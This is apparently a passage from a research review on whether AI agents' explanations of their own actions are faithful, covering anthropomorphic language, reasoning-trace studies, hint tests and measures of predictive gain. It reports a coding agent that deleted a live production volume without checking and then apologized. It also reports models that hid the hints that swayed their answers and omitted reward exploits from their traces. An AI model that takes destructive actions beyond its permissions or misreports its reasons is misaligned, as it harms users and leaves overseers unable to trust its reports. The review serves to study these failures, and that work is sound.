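An unwarranted conclusion can still be true. An agent that apologizes well may be excellent at its job, but the evidence for that is its record of completed work. To find the real ratios, researchers would have to compare what agents with and without a trait say about themselves. In Lee's handwriting study, the model that often criticized its own stereotyping was also the least accurate. This hints that some ratios could fall below 1, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

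### Mental words in programs

The complaint is older than language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized AI researchers for what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and people reading the code then credit the program with understanding or goals that nobody has shown it has. According to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*, McDermott's test is to rename UNDERSTAND as something like G0034 and see whether the program still seems to understand.

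The same test works on an agent's account of itself. If we replace the PocketOS agent's word "guessed" with a meaningless label, we still learn that the agent sent a delete request without checking what the volume was connected to, but we no longer get the impression that it was reckless.

McDermott objected to names without evidence, and some mental descriptions still apply after the renaming. A chess program whose goal module is labelled G0034 still plays to win, and an opponent who predicts its moves on that basis will still do well. The source of the words has changed since 1976. The programmers McDermott described chose their own labels and could have chosen duller ones. A language model has learned from human writing to produce "guessed", "decided" and "should have", so the wishful vocabulary now appears without a programmer choosing it.

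### Who is speaking

People have long talked about gadgets as if they had minds. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. He considers such talk harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. That reason applies less to language models. People ask a model why it failed, which they would not ask a crashed hard drive, and they ask it to try harder. This sometimes works, since telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers.

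Shanahan is concerned about everything that a word like "know" implies. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks a simple question-answering program. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look at a map if she doubted him, whereas the program has produced a likely continuation of the text. Alice can harmlessly say that both knew the answer, but she would be wrong to expect the program to do the other things Bob would do.

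In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his question is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He did not mean, as many readers thought, that language models are merely word predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that go and find things out. A simple chatbot, asked whether a pot is full of water, cannot go and look. Less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. By this standard, "believed" suits a coding agent better than a chatbot, because a coding agent can open a file or query a server and change course. The PocketOS agent didn't check what the volume was connected to, but it could have, so Shanahan's objection has less force against agents of this kind than against the chatbots he first wrote about.

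A different objection concerns who is giving the explanation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that a dialogue agent plays a character, more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. Its example is a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the model generates answers that fit its earlier ones and, when the player gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

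An agent's reasons may be like the object in this game. If asked twice why it deleted the volume, the agent could give two different motives that fit the log equally well. Crane published a single reply. Generating it 20 times would have been an easy check, because conflicting accounts cannot all be faithful. Consistent accounts would prove less, because a model can also repeat a false answer. Shanahan and colleagues observe that this happens when the error is stored in the model's weights, as with a model trained before the 2022 World Cup that keeps naming France as champions.

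On this view, an agent can play an honest or dishonest character, but it cannot literally speak in good faith or set out to deceive. An apology then shows which character the conversation has led the agent to play. When a user has just lost a database, that character is a contrite employee, and in the next session it may be a different one. Companies also use prompts and further training to make their agents friendly, helpful and polite. That would make even an agent without the trait apologize more often, raising the 90% in the invented example and bringing the ratio closer to 1.

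Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had no further training to shape their behavior, and they say it is unclear how well the metaphor holds for models that have. Commercial agents have had such training, and their characters may be more stable. The same paper mentions an easy fix for the 20-questions result, which is to have the agent write its chosen object in a hidden monologue. Models that produce reasoning traces can now do roughly this. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" is further evidence that a model can sometimes access its earlier internal states, and not only the transcript.

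### Reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users should not read the trace as a record of the agent's thinking. If it were one, users could read it and ignore the apology. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and this training typically doesn't check whether the text before the answer is valid. When DeepSeek's R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, its developers presented this as a striking moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" because something has changed in their head, whereas the only change for the model is that its context now includes the word "aha".

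Their best evidence comes from mazes. The researchers trained small models on maze problems along with traces, which are step-by-step records of how a standard search algorithm called A* had solved them. Since A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every trace the models produced. They found only a loose correlation between valid traces and correct paths. They then trained models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models found correct paths at least as often as models trained on the matching traces. On open grids with no walls, where the answer is trivial, a model trained on complicated mazes often produced very long traces and still failed.

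These experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that the trace of any particular commercial agent is meaningless, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable. But they deny that users can rely on such passages when deciding whether to trust an answer, and they cite their own user study, in which traces made people more willing to accept wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, extends the warning to safety monitoring. Other safety researchers agree that the link between traces and behavior is fragile, and urge developers to preserve it for that reason.

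The group's argument doesn't cover explanations that a model writes afterwards, such as the one Crane received, or an agent's commands to other software. A command has to be in a form that the program carrying it out can process. Whatever the PocketOS agent's trace contained, the meaning of its delete request depended only on how Railway's servers processed it. The commands are better evidence of what an agent did than either the trace or the apology.

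### Misleading people by accident

An explanation can mislead people without anyone being dishonest. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish "dark patterns", which designers build to trick users, from pitfalls, harmful effects that nobody intended or foresaw. They found a pitfall in their own work. People with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. One robot justified its moves in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without giving justifications, and the third displayed only numbers, the program's estimates of how good each available action was. Nobody told the viewers what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

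The robots behaved identically, so their performance gave viewers no reason to think one was more intelligent than another. Yet both groups of viewers trusted the numbers more than was warranted. Those who knew about AI associated mathematics with intelligence, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later even though they could not make sense of them at the time. Viewers without that background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

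This is good evidence that people infer ability from the form of an explanation, but it weakens the argument against reason explanations in particular, because the robot that benefited gave no reasons. Designers who replaced every "I wanted" with technical output might just create a different false impression. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the opposite error is also possible, because unfaithful or overly complex explanations can lead users to doubt outputs that would have helped them.

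*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, including Shanahan, 2024) considers how months of use might affect people whose assistants plan and carry out sequences of actions for them. It argues that the features that make these assistants useful, including natural language, greater agency and personalization, also leave people open to inappropriate influence. It recommends that relationships with assistants preserve autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. This is a forecast about assistants in general, not a finding about explanations. It matters to the premise about harm because someone who relies on an agent every day has more occasions to act on a mistaken view of it.

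### The reply that people only speak as if

Defenders have a strong answer to all these critics. People use mental language easily and commit themselves to very little by it, so those who talk about a machine's beliefs are not fooled by their own way of talking. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that anyone watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn will say that he is angry and wants it back, though no viewer thinks that a drawing has feelings. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people describe even moving geometric shapes as if they had motives.

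Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that researchers often run together: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, what mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what robots will do. Someone can describe a robot in mental terms but deny that it has a mind when asked directly. If people normally do this, they hear an agent's account of its reasons more as a character's line in a story than, as the premise has it, testimony from an agent that knows its reasons. The role-play proposal also allows for this. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes the proposal as placing mental attributions inside a "fiction operator", an unspoken prefix such as "in the story".

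Datteri, who criticized the intentional stance for combining two assumptions, argued in 2025 that this reply also conflates attributing a belief to a robot with saying that it has one. In his analysis, to attribute a belief to a robot is to believe that the robot has it, so nobody can attribute a mental state while holding no view about whether it is real. But people can say that a robot has a belief without believing it. He imagines a man called John who says that the robot NAO believes an object is an apple. John may mean it literally. He may instead be an engineer who means that the object detector's output is "apple", or he may be making up a story with a child. Or he may be assuming the belief to work out what NAO will do, as a mathematician assumes a premise to see what follows. John attributes a belief, in Datteri's sense, only in the first case. The other cases are as-if attribution.

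All four Johns use the same sentence, so we can't tell from it which of them is speaking. When users say that the agent "knew the rules", a critic therefore can't conclude that they are mistaken, and a defender can't assume that they are only speaking figuratively. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people's views about whether robots really have minds affect how well they predict what robots will do. Datteri thinks there may be such an effect and that researchers should look for it.

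### Why as-if talk can still mislead

Even if the defenders are right that hardly anyone believes a coding agent has a mind, people could still be badly wrong about what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke quote Dennett's remark that whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs or something else "makes no difference to the nature of the calculation". Dennett meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that people who predict an agent's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it will make the same mistakes whether or not they think those beliefs are real.

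An example from Thellman and Ziemke illustrates this well, though they use it to make a different point. They imagine a street with several kinds of robot, one of which cannot see through glass. A pedestrian waves to this robot from behind a shop window and says that it knows she is there. Even if she is sure that robots know nothing in any deep sense, she will step out in front of it expecting it to stop, because she has worked out what it "knows" from what she would know in its place. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people generally reason about robots by starting from their own perspective and adjusting it, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

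Talking about a machine as if it had a mind is harmless when it creates no false expectations. Shanahan makes this point about a thermostat in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024): someone can say that it "thinks" the room is too cold without expecting to chat with it about the weather. "The agent knows it should ask first" is different, because people will naturally expect the agent to ask. Even a programmer who regards all talk of machine minds as nonsense may read that sentence and leave the agent's permissions as they are, trusting it to ask.

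The comparison with cartoons also fails because an agent, unlike a cartoon character, can send email or move money, and people have to decide whether to give it the password to a production database. Shanahan and colleagues write that someone who has lost real money would find little consolation in knowing that the agent was only playing a role.

Defenders can answer that a user who sees an agent break a rule it has just stated will rely less on the next rule it states, whatever that user thinks about minds. This is probably true of small, frequent mistakes. Learning helps less with rare, serious mistakes, such as destroying the backups, because a user may have to experience one first.

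### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Researchers can measure much of what is in dispute. The defenders' case depends on reason explanations helping people predict an agent's behavior more accurately than they could with no explanation or with a mechanistic one of similar length. If they don't, it hardly matters that they are pleasant to read.

Critics need evidence that reading an agent's reasons raises people's estimates of its competence or honesty by more than its conduct justifies, and that people then accept wrong answers or supervise the agent less closely. Higher trust ratings alone would not be enough. Critics also need to find out whether phrases like "I decided" change how much blame people assign to the agent, its user and the company that deployed it.

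If the as-if reply is right, and people only talk as if the agent had a mind, then those who firmly deny that it has one will not overrate it after reading its apology. If they overrate it about as much as everyone else, telling users that they are dealing with a machine will not solve the problem, and designers will have to change the explanation itself or what the agent is allowed to do.

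## Do an agent's stated reasons predict what it will do next?

Zerilli requires that an explanation track an agent's behavior. Researchers can test this by having observers predict what the agent will do in new cases, with and without reading the explanation.

### How to measure predictive gain

Let A0 be the share of new cases in which an observer correctly predicts the agent's action without an explanation, and A1 the share with one. Then:

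predictive gain = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

The gain is the change in the observer's accuracy divided by her original error rate, which gives the net fraction of her errors that the explanation removes. Suppose a manager has seen how a coding agent handled one task and predicts whether it will ask permission in each of 100 similar tasks. She gets 70 right. After reading the agent's explanation of the original task, she gets 79 right, a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Going from 90 right to 93 is also a gain of 30%, although it adds only three correct predictions. If the explanation misleads her and her score drops from 70 to 64, the gain is −20%.

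Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced this measure for language models as "normalized simulatability gain". It corrects the common mistake of crediting an explanation with all of an observer's accuracy. An observer who correctly predicts 80% of cases after reading an explanation may have learned nothing from it, because she might have reached 80% by assuming that the agent would repeat itself.

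Whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers also depends on the choice of new cases. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Even a perfect explanation might not help the observer predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because she would also need to know what weight the model would assign to the dollar bill.

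### Reasons computed from the agent's goals

An agent's stated reasons are most likely to predict what it will do next if the program is built on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, like the coffee-seeking agent of Winikoff and colleagues. That agent has a goal tree with three ways of getting coffee, each broken down into steps. If it chooses kitchen coffee, it must then choose between fetching its own staff card and borrowing a colleague's.

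Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through an example in which an agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The agent could have borrowed a card, and it had money to buy coffee at the shop. Ann, who has the good coffee machine, was not in her office. When someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the algorithm starts at that action, works up the tree and returns six reasons.

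People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the algorithm removes the reasons that don't bear on that choice, leaving two.

| Reason | Where the algorithm finds it | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | Condition on the action | Yes |
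| A staff card was available | Condition on the kitchen option | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Failed condition on another option | No |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Available alternative not taken | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Available alternative not taken | No |

From the full list, a reader can predict, for example, that the agent would borrow a card if it lost its own while a colleague was around, because it prefers the kitchen to the shop. But the list doesn't show whether the agent would have gone to Ann's office if she had been in, because the algorithm reports an unavailable option whether or not the agent would have chosen it. A reader may wrongly assume that it would have gone. So even a completely faithful explanation may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in an obvious next case. The two-reason answer supports even fewer predictions,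 since it doesn't mention the shop.

Preferences can also depend on circumstances. In the original version of the program, the agent considers quality, price and distance, so its choice between Ann's office and the shop may change when it starts from somewhere else. The algorithm can report which of these factors decided the choice, for example that the agent accepted worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer. An observer can learn more about the next case from that than from the preference alone. In two surveys by Winikoff and colleagues, participants also tended to rank explanations that included preferences above those that left them out.

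Contrastive answers stay short. When Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees, the typical contrastive answer hardly grew once the full explanation had passed ten reasons. Winikoff also analyzed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full, contrastive or no explanations. On a five-point scale, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone). Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

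Participants preferred the contrastive answer in two of the six scenarios and the full answer in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that few people had been wondering about tossing it.

Winikoff asked participants to rate their own understanding of the robot and the drone, but not to predict what either would do. We know from how the program works that these explanations contain accurate information about the agent's next choice, but the surveys don't show whether people use that information.

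### What language models leave out

A language model has no goal tree from which software can read its reasons, so researchers began by influencing a model's answer in a known way and checking whether its explanation mentioned the influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

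The same year, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested how well a model's explanations let people predict its answers to altered versions of a question. They called this counterfactual simulatability. People who relied on the explanations often predicted wrongly. But as Mayne and colleagues point out, the study did not measure how accurately people predicted without explanations, so it could not show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

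Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the work on cues to reasoning models. The researchers asked multiple-choice exam questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed its reasons. When the researchers rewarded models in training for exploiting such hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

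*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favored a particular wrong answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Over 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer least often (35.5%) and one about stolen answer keys most often (79.4%).

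Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, where Anthropic had got 39%. This doesn't show that models have become twice as candid since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of mention, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. A second method of classifying the same traces gave 82.6% overall, and it gave 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% from the main judge. Comparing models tested with the same method is more informative than any single percentage.

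Most users read the final answer and not the trace, but a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces and only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler explanation is that the models were answering exam questions and nobody had asked them to explain their choices. Eftekharizadeh did ask, though, and the small models in that study still hardly ever mentioned the expert who had swayed them.

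Hint tests are limited evidence of whether a model's stated reasons predict its behavior. A model that doesn't mention a professor's opinion planted in the question may still accurately describe how it answers questions without one. And as models get better at ignoring planted hints, researchers have fewer cases to study, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. They therefore measured directly, without hints, how much a model's explanations improve predictions of its behavior.

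### Which explanations help observers

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. Each model chose one of two possible answers and explained its choice. An observer then predicted the model's answer in another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations gave observers a predictive gain of between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

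The gain from explanations varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses. Between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. When models predicted people's incomes, this happened more often if the new case changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed race, sex or age. The failures therefore look more like trouble describing a complicated judgment than attempts to hide a bias.

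This is the best evidence so far that a language model's reasons can help someone predict its behavior, but it isn't clear that the help comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Mayne and colleagues take this difference, which appeared in all five families, as a sign of self-knowledge, but it is small. Explanations from a different family's model, which had only the case and the answer to work from, still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

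Defenders of as-if attribution can accept that, because they only require an explanation to predict what the agent does. It is harder to accept for anyone who treats the agent's account as testimony, because a witness should know something that a well-informed stranger does not.

All of these observers were language models, and people seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes/no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a predictive gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Since the phase with explanations came second, practice may explain part of both increases.

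On a similar task, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points and weaker ones by about 31. On the yes/no questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when a coin flip would match about 50%. Results from model observers are therefore a poor guide to what human readers would learn from the same explanation.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that the new question tested. One explanation mentioned a program offering free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations containing a persuasive detail irrelevant to the answer seemed to mislead volunteers. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer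 concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to show how a convincing explanation can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

GPT-4 is an old model and 28 people is a small sample, so the true gain for today's users could well be higher. The more worrying finding is that confidence rose a lot while accuracy hardly rose.

Both of these studies asked models to choose between two answers, but an agent at work has far more options. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended behavior. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had another model look for surprising responses. For each surprising response, an investigator model edited the prompt and reran it to see which edits changed the behavior. An observer then tried to predict whether a given edit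 would change it.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain themselves. For both models, observers who read the explanations predicted the model's behavior no better than they did from the transcript alone. This was true for five observers, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the models were trained on the investigators' explanations, their new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

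Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from Mayne's because the tasks were different, which is plausible. A patient's form lists only a dozen or so features, so any sensible explanation will mention some of those that matter. In a long conversation, the cause could be a single phrase. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behavior that had surprised an investigator, so their cases were harder to explain than most of what models do. Their study is a closer guide to the PocketOS deletion than the heart-disease forms are, because the deletion was a surprising act in an open-ended task. The forms may be the better comparison for an agent's routine decisions.

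### Does the same reason hold next time?

An explanation can fit one decision but fail on the next because it cites a preference that isn't stable. In one dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle sounds like a reasonable explanation of the original choice, but anyone who relied on it to predict the next one would have been wrong.

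The cause is clearer in a lower-stakes case from Karvonen and colleagues. They asked a Qwen model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 runs, and its trace included the remark that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show to the end, the model picked it four times. The show was just as famous in both positions, so fame can't have been the main reason.

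Some of this instability is random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that its explanations can vary too. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this limited their results by running two models repeatedly on every question. An observer who always knew each model's most common answer would have achieved a predictive gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for a Gemma model. The actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma. The rest comes from explanations that said too little or the wrong thing, or from observers who used them poorly.

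Averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove the effects of wording. In 2025, researchers began disputing whether models have stable preferences at all. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found their choices surprisingly coherent. Larger models' choices came close to fitting a single ranking from worst to best. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues found that the values models expressed in answers to survey questions shifted when the researchers changed how they presented the questions.

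Both could be right. A model may rank outcomes consistently when people ask in one format and somewhat differently when they ask in another. A stated preference would then be reliable only if the next situation resembles the last one in ways that shouldn't matter, and a user can hardly be expected to know which ways those are.

Later results suggest the problem persists. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, predictive gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, where models justify their choices by citing values. In Lee's handwriting study, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, did significantly worse when the prompt said the same three answers came from "a community-college biology final", but not when it called them "a written survey". Karvonen and colleagues encountered behavior so erratic that a slight rewording changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. They filtered out such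 cases because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict them, but their conclusions were the same with those cases included.

A model's preferences can also change when its developer trains it further, and an explanation learned from its old behavior would then be out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, researchers trained models to explain their own behavior and mixed in other training that changed that behavior. The explanations matched the models' new behavior better than the original models' behavior. This shows that explanations can keep up with a changing model, at least if the model has been trained to explain itself.

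None of these experiments tests the kind of statement that Crane received. "I should have asked you first" implies that the agent will ask next time, and testing that would require giving the agent another chance to delete something. Lee's study comes close, but the models criticized their own stereotyping at the end of a session, and Lee measured their accuracy in other sessions that did not contain the criticism. An apology might make the agent more likely to behave as the apology implies later in the same session, because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next action, but a new session does not include that text.

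### Ways to check a stated reason

The simplest check is to compare what the agent says with the record of what it saw and did. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between films or people described in short profiles and say why they had rejected a candidate. The models often said that the candidate's profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. When a model named a specific fact, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. People can catch this kind of error without knowing anything about neural networks. They can also use a log to confirm which checks the PocketOS agent skipped, but not whether it skipped them for the reason it gave.

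One way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it refers to and rerun the decision. If the reason influenced the decision, the decision should change. In one of Rastogi's examples, a model had to say which film's director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length didn't change its choice.

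The stated reasons did not always predict choices so well. When one group of three models chose among four options and only one of the two added sentences changed the answer, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated one. The result was not statistically significant with three other models, or when Rastogi gave the original three models six options. An unrelated sentence also changed the choice more often when it appeared in the profile the model had criticized than in one it hadn't mentioned. A rerun therefore needs a control, because adding any text may change the decision.

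Karvonen and colleagues describe how a thorough set of reruns helped explain why Google's Gemma-3-27B kept misreading a line of code. The line, randomNum(max, min), adds "min" to a random number below "max". For the values 10 and 2, the model gave the range as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but only once in 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the model had evidently relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

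The same method would work on the PocketOS agent, in a copy of the company's system with nothing valuable in it. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that belief led to the deletion, a label marking the volume as live customer data should stop the agent in most runs. If the agent deletes the volume just as often with the label, the guess was not the reason, or at least not an important one. An engineer could test the token and the wording of the rules the same way, if the same version of the model is still available.

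It is no substitute to ask the agent what it would have done. Karvonen and colleagues gave models a hint and then asked whether removing it would have changed their answer. Qwen3-8B said yes practically every time, whether or not it was true, and a much larger Qwen model almost always said no. Training on the results of real reruns made the small model far better at this. In a test where users had stated their own opinion, it went on to say yes in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion would have changed its answer and 9% of those where it wouldn't. But a different model with the same training predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement gives no evidence of special access to its own workings. (Developers also train models to report their own violations, which has more to do with honesty.)

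Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's own account. Some answer questions about the activity, and others describe it at each word. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to observers predicting the effect of prompt edits, and none led to better predictions than reading the transcript. The tools usually detected both the feature the edit changed and the behavior it caused, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

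The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual goal. A planted secret shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

Rerunning a model with an edited prompt can't show for certain whether it behaved well because it suspected a test, since any edit that removes the suspicion may change other things too. Developers most want tools that look inside the model for questions like this, but these are also the questions where it is hardest to tell whether the tool got the answer right. Anthropic used such tools on these kinds of questions in its published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedged most of the examples.

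## Do explanations make people overrate an agent's competence?

Hong and Roth's volunteers grew much more confident in their predictions after reading GPT-4's explanations, although the predictions hardly improved. Critics of reason explanations worry that an explanation can also raise a reader's opinion of the agent's ability without giving her any evidence of it. Researchers have mostly tested for this effect with language models that answer questions and then argue for their answers, so the results may not fully apply to agents that act.

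### What overrating means when models are strong

In the simplest case, people overrate an agent when they expect it to succeed more often than it does. The best models are now hard to overrate in this way on everyday questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, but the five best models still answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try.

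The same five models averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across close variants of a question. Random errors adding up over several answers could explain much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and fails at random, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. A user can therefore judge an agent's chances on one task correctly and still expect far too much of it over a day's work.

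Failures also cluster in particular abilities, such as visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the abilities but trailed a rival at perceiving color. Someone who has watched a model solve a physics problem has little reason to suspect that it will miscount the objects in a photograph, because a person who could do the physics could also count.

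Overrating a strong model, then, mostly means misjudging where it fails. If an agent gets 97 of 100 tasks right, a user who is 97% confident in each result is right on average, but she will accept all three failures. To help her catch them, an explanation has to make her more willing to accept good results than bad ones. If it makes her equally more willing to accept both, it only makes the agent look better. The most useful experiments therefore report separately how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

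### Length and fluency

People tend to be more confident in an answer when its explanation is longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions that a language model had answered and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In one experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

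People's confidence rose with each increase in the explanation's length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no argument.

Readers scored about 0.6 in another experiment, where they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained information that would have helped readers but that the explanations did not convey.

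Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with explanations and how confident they felt. They gave 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and ChatGPT had written an explanation for every answer, right or wrong. Participants saw some answers with the explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither, and then gave their own answers.

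| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

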